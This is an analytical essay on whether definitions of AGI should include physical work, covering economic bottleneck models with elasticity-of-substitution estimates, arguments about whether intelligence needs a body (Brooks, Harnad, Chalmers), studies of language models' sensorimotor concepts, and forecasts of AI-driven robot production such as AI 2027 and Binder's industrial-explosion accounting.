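The usual baseline for how much work can be done from home comes from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who studied nearly 1,000 American occupations at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Using surveys about working conditions, they ruled out an occupation if, for example, most people in it worked outdoors every day, the average worker dealt with violent people at least once a week, or the average worker used email less than once a month. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and, because they pay better than average, about 46% of wages.

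Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* looks at tasks instead of whole jobs. A researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, had GPT-4o label every task in the US government's database of occupations as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of the tasks were labeled remote, close to Dingel and Neiman's 37%, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. Counting just the top three tasks raised this to 18%.

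The gap probably reflects different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs people could keep doing from home in an emergency, when a video call with a doctor was an acceptable substitute for a clinic visit. Epoch AI wanted to know what an AI agent with a computer could take over. The stricter figures also make Andrej Karpathy's guess that 10% to 20% of the economy is pure knowledge work look less pessimistic. Karpathy seems to have meant something like whole jobs, while Dingel and Neiman's 46% is the share of pay in jobs that people could do from home if they had to.

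All of these figures are below half. A system that could do all remote work and nothing else would therefore fall short of OpenAI's threshold of "most economically valuable work", though by the wage measure it would come fairly close in the United States. It would probably fall further short in countries where more people farm.

### Why the slower work sets the limit

Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up nearly all the time. Automating only 40% of the work can therefore still be a serious problem, even if AI does that 40% a thousand times faster.

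Suppose a firm needs 40 days to plan a building and 60 days to build it, and does one after the other. If AI makes the planning instant, each building takes 60 days instead of 100, so the firm can build 1.67 times as many a year. Making the AI smarter or faster after that doesn't increase the firm's output.

A simple model of the whole economy has the same form:

Y = 1 / (0.4/C + 0.6/P)

Y is total output, C is the amount of cognitive work and P is the amount of physical work. C and P both start at 1, so Y does too. The 0.4 is a round number between Epoch AI's 34% of tasks and Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages. If P stays at 1, doubling C raises output by 25%, multiplying it by ten raises output by 56%, and multiplying it by a hundred raises output by 66%. As C grows without limit, 0.4/C shrinks toward zero and Y approaches 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so more cognitive work alone can raise output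 by at most 67%.

If that took five years, the economy would grow by about 11% a year, several times the current rate but well below the 20–30% that Cotra's definition of TAI requires. If it took only two years, growth would be about 29% a year, which is in Cotra's range, but it would then stop. It's a matter of judgment whether that would count as a second industrial revolution, but it doesn't sound much like the first, when growth continued.

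The ceiling depends heavily on the share of work that AI can do. It is 52% with Epoch AI's share of 34%, and 85% with the 46% share from wages. The same arithmetic applies within a single job. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses a remark by Dario Amodei that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% could expand to fill the worker's day. A lawyer in that position could handle up to ten times as many cases. If AI can do only a third of a nurse's job, the nurse can care for at most one and a half times as many patients.

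So far the model has kept physical work fixed at its starting level, but some of the people who lost desk jobs would move into physical ones. If half of them did, and were as good at it as existing workers, physical work would rise by a third and the limit on output would go from 1.67 to 2.22 times its starting level. If all of them did, the limit would reach 2.78, which over five years is growth of nearly 23% a year, enough to meet Cotra's threshold without robots. That would require turning every accountant and programmer into a competent builder, farmer or nurse in five years, and finding tools and sites for them all, so it is unlikely to happen that fast. Still, retraining people and building robots are alternative ways to raise the same limit.

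### When desk work can replace physical work

The ceiling exists because the model makes cognitive and physical work hard to swap. Economists describe how easily producers can swap two inputs with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, producers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. A general version of the model is

Y = (0.4·C^ρ + 0.6·P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

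The building example corresponds to σ = 0.5. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level when cognitive work grows and physical work stays fixed.

| σ | C = 2 | C = 10 | C = 100 | Limit as C grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.30 | 2.16 | 3.59 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 2.51 | 6.31 | None |
| 2 | 1.36 | 3.48 | 21.2 | None |

The ceiling is quite high when σ is 0.8 and disappears once σ reaches 1. Epoch AI gives historical examples on both sides of 1. Machines made farming far more productive, but people didn't want unlimited food, and agriculture shrank to 1–2% of American output. Power looms made cloth cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that textiles became a larger part of the British economy. The disagreement about AI is partly about whether desk work's share of the economy will shrink as farming's did or grow as textiles' did.

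Epoch AI considers two cases for the United States. In both, AI multiplies the supply of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and about half of the displaced people move to other work. With σ at 0.5, the economy doubles, which over a decade would mean growth of just over 7% a year. With σ at 10, it grows more than tenfold, or over 25% a year for a decade. The AI system is the same in both cases and neither includes robots, but only the second meets Cotra's definition of TAI.

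The Epoch AI researcher considers the second case more likely, partly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of American workers began working from home in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working altogether. The researcher argues that output should have fallen much further if in-person work were essential and hard to replace. Fitting the model to the data gave a σ of 12.9, which the researcher says to treat with great caution.

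The inference is shaky because a manager who moved meetings online in 2020 was doing the same cognitive work in a different place. That many people could do this suggests their work had never really needed an office, not that extra management could have replaced the people who stocked shelves or drove ambulances. The researcher accepts this reading as possible but replies that the gains from AI would then be large anyway, because more work would turn out to be remote. That is true up to a point, but if σ is 0.5, even a remote share of 60% raises the ceiling to only 2.5 times current output before anyone changes jobs.

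The other evidence comes from comparing workers with and without a college education. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put σ between 1 and 3, but that the true value might be nearer 4 because studies with low estimates were more likely to be published. This comparison doesn't cleanly separate cognitive from physical work, since surgeons work with their hands and call-center staff without degrees work entirely by phone. Past changes in the workforce were also closer to a doubling than to a hundredfold increase. In the table above, doubling cognitive work gives almost the same result whether σ is 0.5 or 2, while a hundredfold increase gives results that differ by a factor of nearly 13. Past changes are therefore a poor guide to what happens when one kind of labor becomes practically free.

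A very high σ is also hard to reconcile with daily life, because it implies that the economy could become ten times as large with little more building, cooking and nursing than today. For that to happen, people would have to want far more software, advice and entertainment, or better designs would have to make each hour of physical work much more productive. The second is more plausible. For example, engineers can design a factory that makes house parts, which lets the same builders finish more houses.

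Economists are also far from a consensus on how AI will affect growth, according to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl. They point to the stark contrast between Daron Acemoglu and Chad Jones, two of the most prolific economists on the subject. In a talk described in the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones focused on whether bottlenecks will sharply limit growth over the next twenty years.

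### Laboratories and GDP in 2026

Science is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI already does much of the reading, writing and analysis, while many experiments still need people and equipment. Under the model, if C rises faster than P, untested ideas will pile up.

Some evidence from 2026 supports counting physical work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing, which don't require a laboratory, made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Still, 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

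Science can keep speeding up even when testing is the bottleneck, and not all testing is physical. A mathematician's backlog, for example, might consist of proofs to check. Ideas also differ in quality, so a laboratory can learn more from the same number of experiments by choosing them better. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes this as a problem of selection: before an idea reaches the laboratory, someone has to weigh how plausible it is, what testing it would cost and how much uncertainty the result would remove. With Google's Co-Scientist, which generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses, human experts made the final choice of what to test in the laboratory. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) adds that where experiments remain the slowest step, AI can improve the design of the next one by comparing a hypothesis with far more past results than any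 person could.

Suppose a laboratory can test 100 compounds a year and finds one that works. If AI chose the compounds well enough that five worked, the laboratory would make five times as many discoveries with no additional physical work. It would reach its ceiling only when all 100 worked, which is a hundredfold increase instead of 67%. In this example, thinking can replace a good deal of physical work. It can replace much less in an experiment that simply takes a long time, such as following patients for ten years to see who falls ill.

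National statistics provide less evidence about the dispute than they might seem to. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in the stock market. Data-center spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but most of the equipment came from abroad, and imports don't add to GDP.

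The 0.3% estimate covers spending on buildings and machines, not the value of the work AI does, so a data center full of idle chips would have raised GDP by just as much. It leaves out gains in productivity, where any effect of AI's cognitive work should appear. Furman believes these gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI has had small effects on productivity so far. They attributed the recent improvement in productivity mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

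People who believe in bottlenecks would expect small effects, but slow adoption explains them equally well. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The supply of cognitive work has barely changed in those firms, so they aren't evidence of what would happen if it became unlimited.

Furman's construction figures bear more directly on physical capacity. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, American spending on building factories fell by 22% and on warehouses by 13%, even as data centers boomed. Furman notes that extra demand from AI tends to push up interest rates, which discourages other investment. If physical work is the bottleneck, the boom may be making that bottleneck slightly worse in the short run.

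## The case that intelligence itself needs a body

Some roboticists, psychologists and philosophers think that a system without a body can't become generally intelligent, however much text it is trained on. If they are right, the dispute over whether physical work belongs in the definition would matter much less, because developers would have to build robots even to achieve purely cognitive AGI.

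The claim that intelligence itself needs a body means that no system can be generally intelligent unless it has, or once had, a body. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that a body helps a system learn or do some things, which hardly anyone denies. Robohub's *why intelligence requires both body and brain* describes the finding that experienced Tetris players rotate a falling shape on the screen to see how it would fit, rather than just imagining it, and solve the problem faster that way. That is good evidence for the weaker claim, but it doesn't show that someone who couldn't press the buttons would be unable to think.

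### Brooks and the soda cans

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which says that an intelligent system's representations have to be grounded in the physical world. The hypothesis requires engineers to connect the system to the world through sensors and actuators, because typed input and output don't count as grounding. Most AI researchers in the 1980s took the opposite approach. They wrote programs that reasoned with symbols, and assumed that someone else would eventually connect those symbols to cameras and motors.

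Brooks's group built robots to test the idea. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from desks. Its parts coordinated without sending one another messages. The can-finding system drove the robot until it faced a can and then stopped. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and extended the arm once they stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Herbert didn't need an internal model of the room because it could always sense the room directly.

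Brooks went further in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), arguing that explicit internal models get in the way at simple levels of intelligence. Müller replied in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2007) that Brooks's robots had about as much representation as traditional AI and differed from it in lacking central control. If Müller is right, Herbert is evidence about how to organize a controller and has little bearing on whether a mind needs a body.

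Brooks relied on evolution to extend his argument from soda cans to human intelligence. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that language and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". This resembles Moravec's explanation of why tasks that are easy for people are hard for robots, but Brooks drew the stronger conclusion that AI researchers should start with movement and work up.

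Brooks considered the opposite reading, in which symbols were the key invention and researchers could skip the early stages. He rejected it because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. That comparison was reasonable in 1990, but because it included only robots, it couldn't show how far a system might get if it never had to move.

Brooks called the hypothesis an empirical one, to be judged on the evidence. He hasn't given it up, and according to Wladawsky-Berger, he recently republished a 2011 paper arguing for embodied intelligence.

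### The symbol grounding problem

Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would find that every definition leads to more characters, and would never learn what any of them refers to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his question of how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

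Harnad answered that the senses supply the first meanings. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains it, perception grounds a basic set of symbols, and a system can then build the rest by combining them. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a striped horse". In a blog post, *“Body Awareness”?*, Harnad says that a robot which has grounded a minimal set of words directly can learn everything else through verbal definitions. But it must start with those directly grounded words, and Harnad denies that anyone can take a finished language model and ground it by attaching sensors to individual words.

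The problem may not apply to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad originally aimed it only at symbolic AI, the kind of program that Brooks was also attacking. Language models learn from statistics instead of following hand-written rules. Harnad thinks they have the problem anyway. *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025), written as a conversation with GPT-4, distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, T2 and T3. T2 requires a machine to converse like a person. T3 also requires it to do what a person can do in the physical world.

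Harnad thinks T2 isn't enough because of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument. If a program could pass T2 in Chinese, Searle could carry out its instructions by hand and give perfect answers in Chinese without understanding a word. The argument doesn't work against a robot that passes T3, because seeing and moving are not just a matter of following instructions, so Searle could not do everything the robot does by carrying out its program.

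Harnad's argument has little to do with whether developers need robots to build AGI. He divides understanding into a doing part and a feeling part, and says GPT-4 has the first "to an astounding extent". The definitions of AGI from Google DeepMind and from Hendrycks and colleagues depend only on what a system can do. Even if Harnad is right that ChatGPT means nothing by its words, a successor could still do an expert's desk work and qualify as AGI.

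### Kittens, babies and routers

Developmental psychologists have a version of this claim called the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that intelligence develops as an infant acts on the world and perceives the results. A baby who drops a spoon feels it leave the hand, sees it fall and hears it land. The baby can learn from how these sensations fit together, and also chooses what to drop next.

In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Huawei researchers Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) build on this tradition and call embodied AI the necessary next step toward AGI. Their evidence includes an experiment with kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein raised the kittens in the dark, except during sessions in pairs on a small carousel. One kitten turned the carousel by walking, while the other rode in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that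 walked developed normal vision.

The experiment is a striking demonstration that kittens need to move, as well as see, to learn to guide their movements by sight. The tests covered skills such as putting out a paw before touching down on a surface, and nobody tested whether the passengers were worse at anything resembling reasoning. The passengers also caught up after a couple of days of moving around freely in the light.

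Paolo and colleagues' main complaint about language models is that the models learn from a fixed collection of data and then stop, and that nothing happens to them if what they say is false. An embodied agent, they argue, would go on learning from the consequences of its actions and would come to value the truth. The complaint about learning was fair at the time, since GPT-5 later scored zero for long-term memory storage on the Hendrycks test. But their remedy doesn't require a robot. One of their examples is an intelligent network router that senses traffic and learns to direct it. They even consider social media recommender systems closer to embodiment than language models are, because recommenders learn continually from their users.

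The most explicit recent statement of the strong claim comes from an August 2025 workshop. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for generally intelligent agents. They argue that humans and animals are the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent, and all of them have bodies. The complex behavior of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is also evolutionarily continuous with that of humans.

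The fact that humans and animals all have bodies is weak evidence that intelligence needs one, because natural examples show one way of doing something without ruling out others. Humans and animals are also all made of cells, and few people conclude that AGI must be too. Before the airplane, everything heavier than air that could take off, steer and land under its own power flapped its wings.

Fellous and colleagues grant that language models may already be showing "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. This is a prediction about what AI can do only if there is a test that a simulated general intelligence would fail. Without such a test, nothing a language model achieves could count against the hypothesis.

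### Chalmers's mind without senses

The most direct reply to the argument from grounding comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he argues against the thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He includes proprioception and other bodily senses in that capacity, and says his arguments work equally well against the view that thinking requires movement.

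Because the thesis covers every possible thinker, one possible exception would refute it. Chalmers calls a thinker with no senses a "pure thinker". The 11th-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something close to one, a man created floating in space, with his vision covered and his limbs not touching, who would still be aware that he existed. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers prefers to imagine an AI system with no inputs at all. It starts by judging that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

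Chalmers argues that if we can coherently imagine this, we should presume it is possible unless something rules it out. He considers five theories that might rule it out, each of which says that thinking depends on one of the following: sensory representations, connections to the environment, external tools, the body or action. In each case, he finds much better evidence that *some* thinking depends on these things than that all of it does. For example, the concept of red may well be partly sensory, but it is hard to see why the concept of two would be.

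A pure thinker would have serious limitations. It couldn't fully grasp what "red", "painful" or "walking" means, or know how to ride a bicycle. Arguably it couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect its thoughts to him. But Chalmers points out that language would supply much of what is missing. Most people who think about Obama have never met him. They learned his name from others, in a chain that leads back to him, and a machine that reads text could do the same. On this view, a language model's words are connected to the world through the people who wrote the text it learned from.

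This argument succeeds as a reply to people who say that language models can't think *because* they have no senses, and Chalmers doesn't claim more for it. It is less helpful on general intelligence, because imagining a pure thinker doesn't tell engineers how to build one, and a mind that knew only arithmetic and logic would not be general. Chalmers also thinks a human born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think.

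Chalmers's remarks on whether senses *improve* thinking are more relevant to developers. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams with and without image processing, and the two versions usually got equal or very similar scores. Other researchers found that models trained only on text represent colors and directions in nearly the same arrangement as models that also process images. Brief training is enough to adapt a text model's representations for controlling a body. This last result challenges Harnad's view that grounding has to start at the bottom, although Harnad could reply that a robot that moves correctly still doesn't understand anything.

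### What counts as a body?

Many current AI systems process images and video, run programs or act in simulated worlds. Whether they have bodies depends on the definition. Brooks wanted real sensors and motors. Fellous and colleagues accept a simulated system, as long as it is autonomous, keeps its identity over time and acts on an environment that affects it in return. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, includes animated avatars and the assistants in smart glasses, but excludes agents that exist only on the web and have no visual form. By that rule, a chatbot could gain a body by being given an animated face, and it is hard to see how this would make it more intelligent.

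It helps to break "having a body" into its parts.

| System | Senses something besides text? | Acts and gets feedback? | Moves physical things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on text | No | No | No |
| Model trained on images and video | Yes | No | No |
| Agent that writes and runs programs | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Agent in a simulated world | Simulated senses | Yes | No |
| Robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

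A model that learns from video is like the kitten in the basket. It sees a great deal, but its actions don't change what it sees. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is more like the kitten that walked, even though it has no body.

This creates a dilemma for the strong claim. If agents that run programs count as embodied, the claim may be true, but it gives no reason to build a robot, because such agents are already common. If they don't count, defenders of the claim have to explain what physical matter contributes to general intelligence that a program or a simulation can't. One possible answer is detail, since real objects slip, bend and stick in ways that simulators get wrong. That is a good reason to train robots on real objects, but it isn't obvious why other tasks, such as drafting a contract, would require knowing exactly how a wet cup slips.

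Under the broader definitions, the claim still implies that a model that learned only from a fixed collection of text, and never tried anything, could not become generally intelligent. That might be true, but it is no longer a claim about bodies in the ordinary sense.

### What language models know about flowers

If bodies matter for concepts, language models should differ most from people on the concepts that depend most on the senses and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Some ratings had no direct connection to the senses, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Others concerned six senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and the rest concerned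 movement, such as how much one experiences a flower through actions of the torso. The researchers gave four models much the same instructions as the human raters.

They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. For each model, the table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that it did worse.

| Model | Not sensory or motor (7) | Sensory (6) | Motor (5) |
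|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **All four** | **16 of 28** | **4 of 24** | **2 of 20** |

Believers in embodiment would predict this pattern. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports how closely the two OpenAI models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings. For whether a word is positive or negative, both correlations exceeded 0.90. For how much a word involves the feet and legs, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

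But GPT-4's results also suggest that much of the gap can close without a body. The correlation for how visual a word is rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, which had learned from images. GPT-4 generally improved most on the dimensions most closely related to vision, and how closely a dimension was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement (26% for Google's two models). GPT-4 also improved on touch, though it had no sense of touch. It differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the images were responsible.

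The poor motor scores also have a simpler explanation. Xu and colleagues mention that people may seldom write about the movements involved in everyday things, in which case the models lacked the data. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports a later finding that supports this. When researchers trained models on some of the human sensory and motor ratings, the models' own ratings improved substantially. The models didn't need a body for this improvement, since they were trained only on numbers.

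All four models are now very old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, they gave each model 293 nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotion, social life, and verbal association, then compared the mix for each word with people's. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models weren't reliably closer to people.

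When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to *rate* 751 nouns on 14 dimensions such as color, touch and emotion, the best correlation was about 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better. The models evidently contain much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it the same way when they answer freely.

This shows that language models think about justice somewhat differently from people, but not that they think about it worse. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) proposes a fair test of whether grounding matters, which is to look for measurable differences between models that have it and models that don't. The word-rating studies find differences in how closely models resemble people, but the relevant differences for a definition of AGI would be in how well models solve problems.

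Tests of physical and spatial reasoning come closer to that. Visual processing was one of GPT-5's weaker abilities on the Hendrycks test, and in September 2025 Fung and colleagues reported that language models did badly on a Meta benchmark of planning actions in the physical world. Models that combined vision and language did better, but still made up plans that wouldn't work. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. As a remedy, Fung and colleagues propose a "world model", a system that learns to predict what will happen next and what an action would change. It can learn much of this from video, so even persistent failure at physical reasoning would not show that a body is the only remedy.

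### People who can't feel or move

Ian Waterman was 19 when an illness destroyed the nerves that carried touch and proprioception from his body below the neck. His muscles still worked, and he could still feel pain and temperature, but he no longer knew where his limbs were unless he looked at them. At first he couldn't sit up. Over many months he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and thinking about each movement. If the lights went out, he was liable to fall over.

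*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) illustrates grounding with a thumbs-up. You can make the gesture with your eyes closed because you know what it feels like, and this feeling is part of what the gesture means to you. After Waterman lost the feeling, he still knew what a thumbs-up means and was as intelligent as before. So a mind can keep thinking without constant proprioception. But Waterman had 19 years of normal sensation first, and the strong claim, as most people would defend it, allows for a body that someone used to have.

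Cases from birth or infancy are therefore more informative. The Irish writer Christy Brown was born with severe cerebral palsy and had good control only of his left foot, which he learned to write and paint with. He did very little of the grasping and crawling that babies usually do, but he became a novelist. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand, and earned a university degree. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight had concepts of color much like those of sighted people, which they must have acquired largely through language.

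These cases refute some specific versions of the claim by showing that general intelligence doesn't require sight, hearing or the ordinary use of one's hands. They can't refute the strong claim, because everyone in them had a body and used it. Brown had the use of a foot, and could see and hear. Keller had touch, smell and taste, as Chalmers notes, and could walk around and handle things. Perhaps a person can do without any one part of the body but still needs some of them.

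Even a person who had never sensed anything would be a poor comparison for AI. A newborn without senses would have nothing to learn from, whereas a language model learns from an enormous amount of text written by people who could see, hear and walk.

### Proofs without hands

Systems without bodies have now done deep intellectual work. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle so that it points in all directions. Mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025. The models found the proof on October 18, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a programming language that lets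 a computer check every step.

The subject of the proof makes it especially relevant. Chalmers was cautious about geometry, because thinking about space might depend on having perceived it. The Kakeya problem is as spatial as mathematics gets, and starts from an object that anyone can hold. Yet the models that solved it had never turned a needle. (It is also true that no human has turned one in seven dimensions, so experience of the physical world may be less useful here than it sounds.)

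*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The problems were unpublished, so the model can't simply have remembered the answers. Each had a definite answer, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

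These results refute the version of the strong claim that says a system dealing only in text and other data must remain superficial. They also count heavily against Brooks's hypothesis, by the standard he set for it. He expected that systems with typed input and output would not lead to intelligence, and that reasoning would come after movement. But AI can now do research in mathematics and theoretical physics, while robots are still learning to do housework. This supports Brooks's view that movement is harder to engineer than reasoning, but shows that it doesn't have to come first.

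These results don't settle whether a system can be *generally* intelligent without a body. Mathematics is where a body should matter least, and even Chalmers's pure thinker could do some of it. In the physics problems, someone had already turned a messy physical situation into a precise question. A test more favorable to embodiment would be noticing that an instrument is giving odd readings and working out that somebody has knocked it. Still, anyone who thinks *cognitive* generality requires a body now has to name a cognitive task that bodiless systems will go on failing, and these systems keep succeeding at the obvious candidates.

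The results also don't show that AI could have become this capable if nobody had ever had a body. The models learned from the writing of people who had bodies, so they may depend indirectly on human senses. This is compatible with Morris and colleagues' caveat that a system might need a body to acquire some of its knowledge of the world, because the body needn't be the system's own. For developers, this dependence makes little practical difference because the text already exists.

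The weak claim still stands, and the best evidence for it is the amount of text that models need. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training data would take a person 20,000 years to read. A child learns to talk in a few years, from far fewer words. Part of the explanation may be that children can see, touch and try things, although children born blind also learn to talk from far fewer words, so sight can't be the whole explanation. If bodies do make learning much more efficient, a company that trained its models on robots might reach AGI sooner or more cheaply than one that didn't, which would make robots a good investment but not a requirement.

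## The case that robots will follow from cognitive ability

Some people leave robots out of their definition because they expect cognitive AI to lead to them. They expect that a system that did research as well as the best scientists and engineers would soon work out how to build and control good robots. If they are right, AI would meet a definition that requires only cognitive work a few years before it met one that also requires physical work, and the two definitions would describe nearly the same event.

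If AI could soon do physical work as well, the limit on how far desk work alone can raise output would hardly matter. But if good robots took another thirty years, anyone using a cognitive-only definition might announce the transformation of the economy decades too early.

### From automated research to a robot economy

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which is any AI system or collection of systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. New ideas don't lead to many new researchers now, because the human population grows slowly whatever people invent. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to run the copies, so more ideas would lead to more researchers, who would have more ideas.

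Karnofsky introduced PASTA partly to avoid arguments about AGI, since he thinks something narrower would be enough to transform the world. He doesn't say whether PASTA needs a body. Most of the activities he lists are desk work, such as reading papers, designing experiments and planning manufacturing processes, but the work also requires someone to handle test tubes. The essay gives no doubling time, and it mentions robots only as armies that PASTA might lead to.

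AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and several colleagues, describes how robots could follow from cognitive ability. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, and by that December it is much better than any human at every cognitive task. The physical economy changes only after that, in 2028, when the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI designs the factories and people build them. The AI instructs the workers at every stage through phones or augmented-reality glasses. The factories make robots, which help build better factories, which make better robots. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. On its own, this new economy would double in about a year, and trade with the old one makes it grow faster.

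In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (80000_Hours, 2025), Kokotajlo suggested converting car factories first, because cars and robots use similar parts. He thought AI could manage the conversion about five times as fast as the United States converted its industry for the Second World War. He pointed to grass, which doubles in a few weeks, and algae, which double in hours, as an upper bound on later growth. These examples show that physics permits such rapid doubling, but nobody knows how to build a factory that can do it.

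AI 2027 supports its figure of about a year by noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence, because a car factory buys its steel, glass and electronics from other factories, and cars are much simpler than the machines that make them. An economy that doubles also has to reproduce its mines, power stations and machine tools.

The research group Forethought calls this kind of growth an "industrial explosion", and AI 2027 largely agrees with its account. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) provides the accounting that the comparison with car factories leaves out. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaced every worker with robots and computer chips in the calculation, then worked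 out how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested its output in expanding itself. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building factories any faster would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff them. An economy that could manufacture its own workers wouldn't have this problem. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

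Binder assumes no superintelligence and no new technology, which makes the calculation more persuasive than the one in AI 2027. The calculation also allows for a slow start, because today's economy has few robots and not enough of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

The calculation holds even with fairly bad robots. Binder finds that making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change the growth rate, because they account for a small share of output. A robot that works at a tenth of the speed costs about ten times as much per job, so slow robots would be good enough if they eventually finished the job, though the tables can't show whether they would.

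Binder argues separately that a system that could do all remote jobs expertly could also operate a robot. Those jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, and doing all of them would require real-time control, spatial reasoning, an understanding of how objects behave and the ability to keep learning. But the argument depends on the system doing every remote job. Some of those jobs involve steering robots, so the conclusion is partly true by definition, as with Amodei's "powerful AI". A system that did 95% of remote jobs could replace many office workers without having learned real-time control.

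### Why remote-controlled robots are rare

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were far from sure that even cheap AGI would bring good enough robots by 2043. In a 2023 online discussion with Sanders, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, argued that how good the robots must be depends completely on how good the AI is. He thought weak AI would need bodies far better than human ones, while powerful AI could manage with the robots that already existed.

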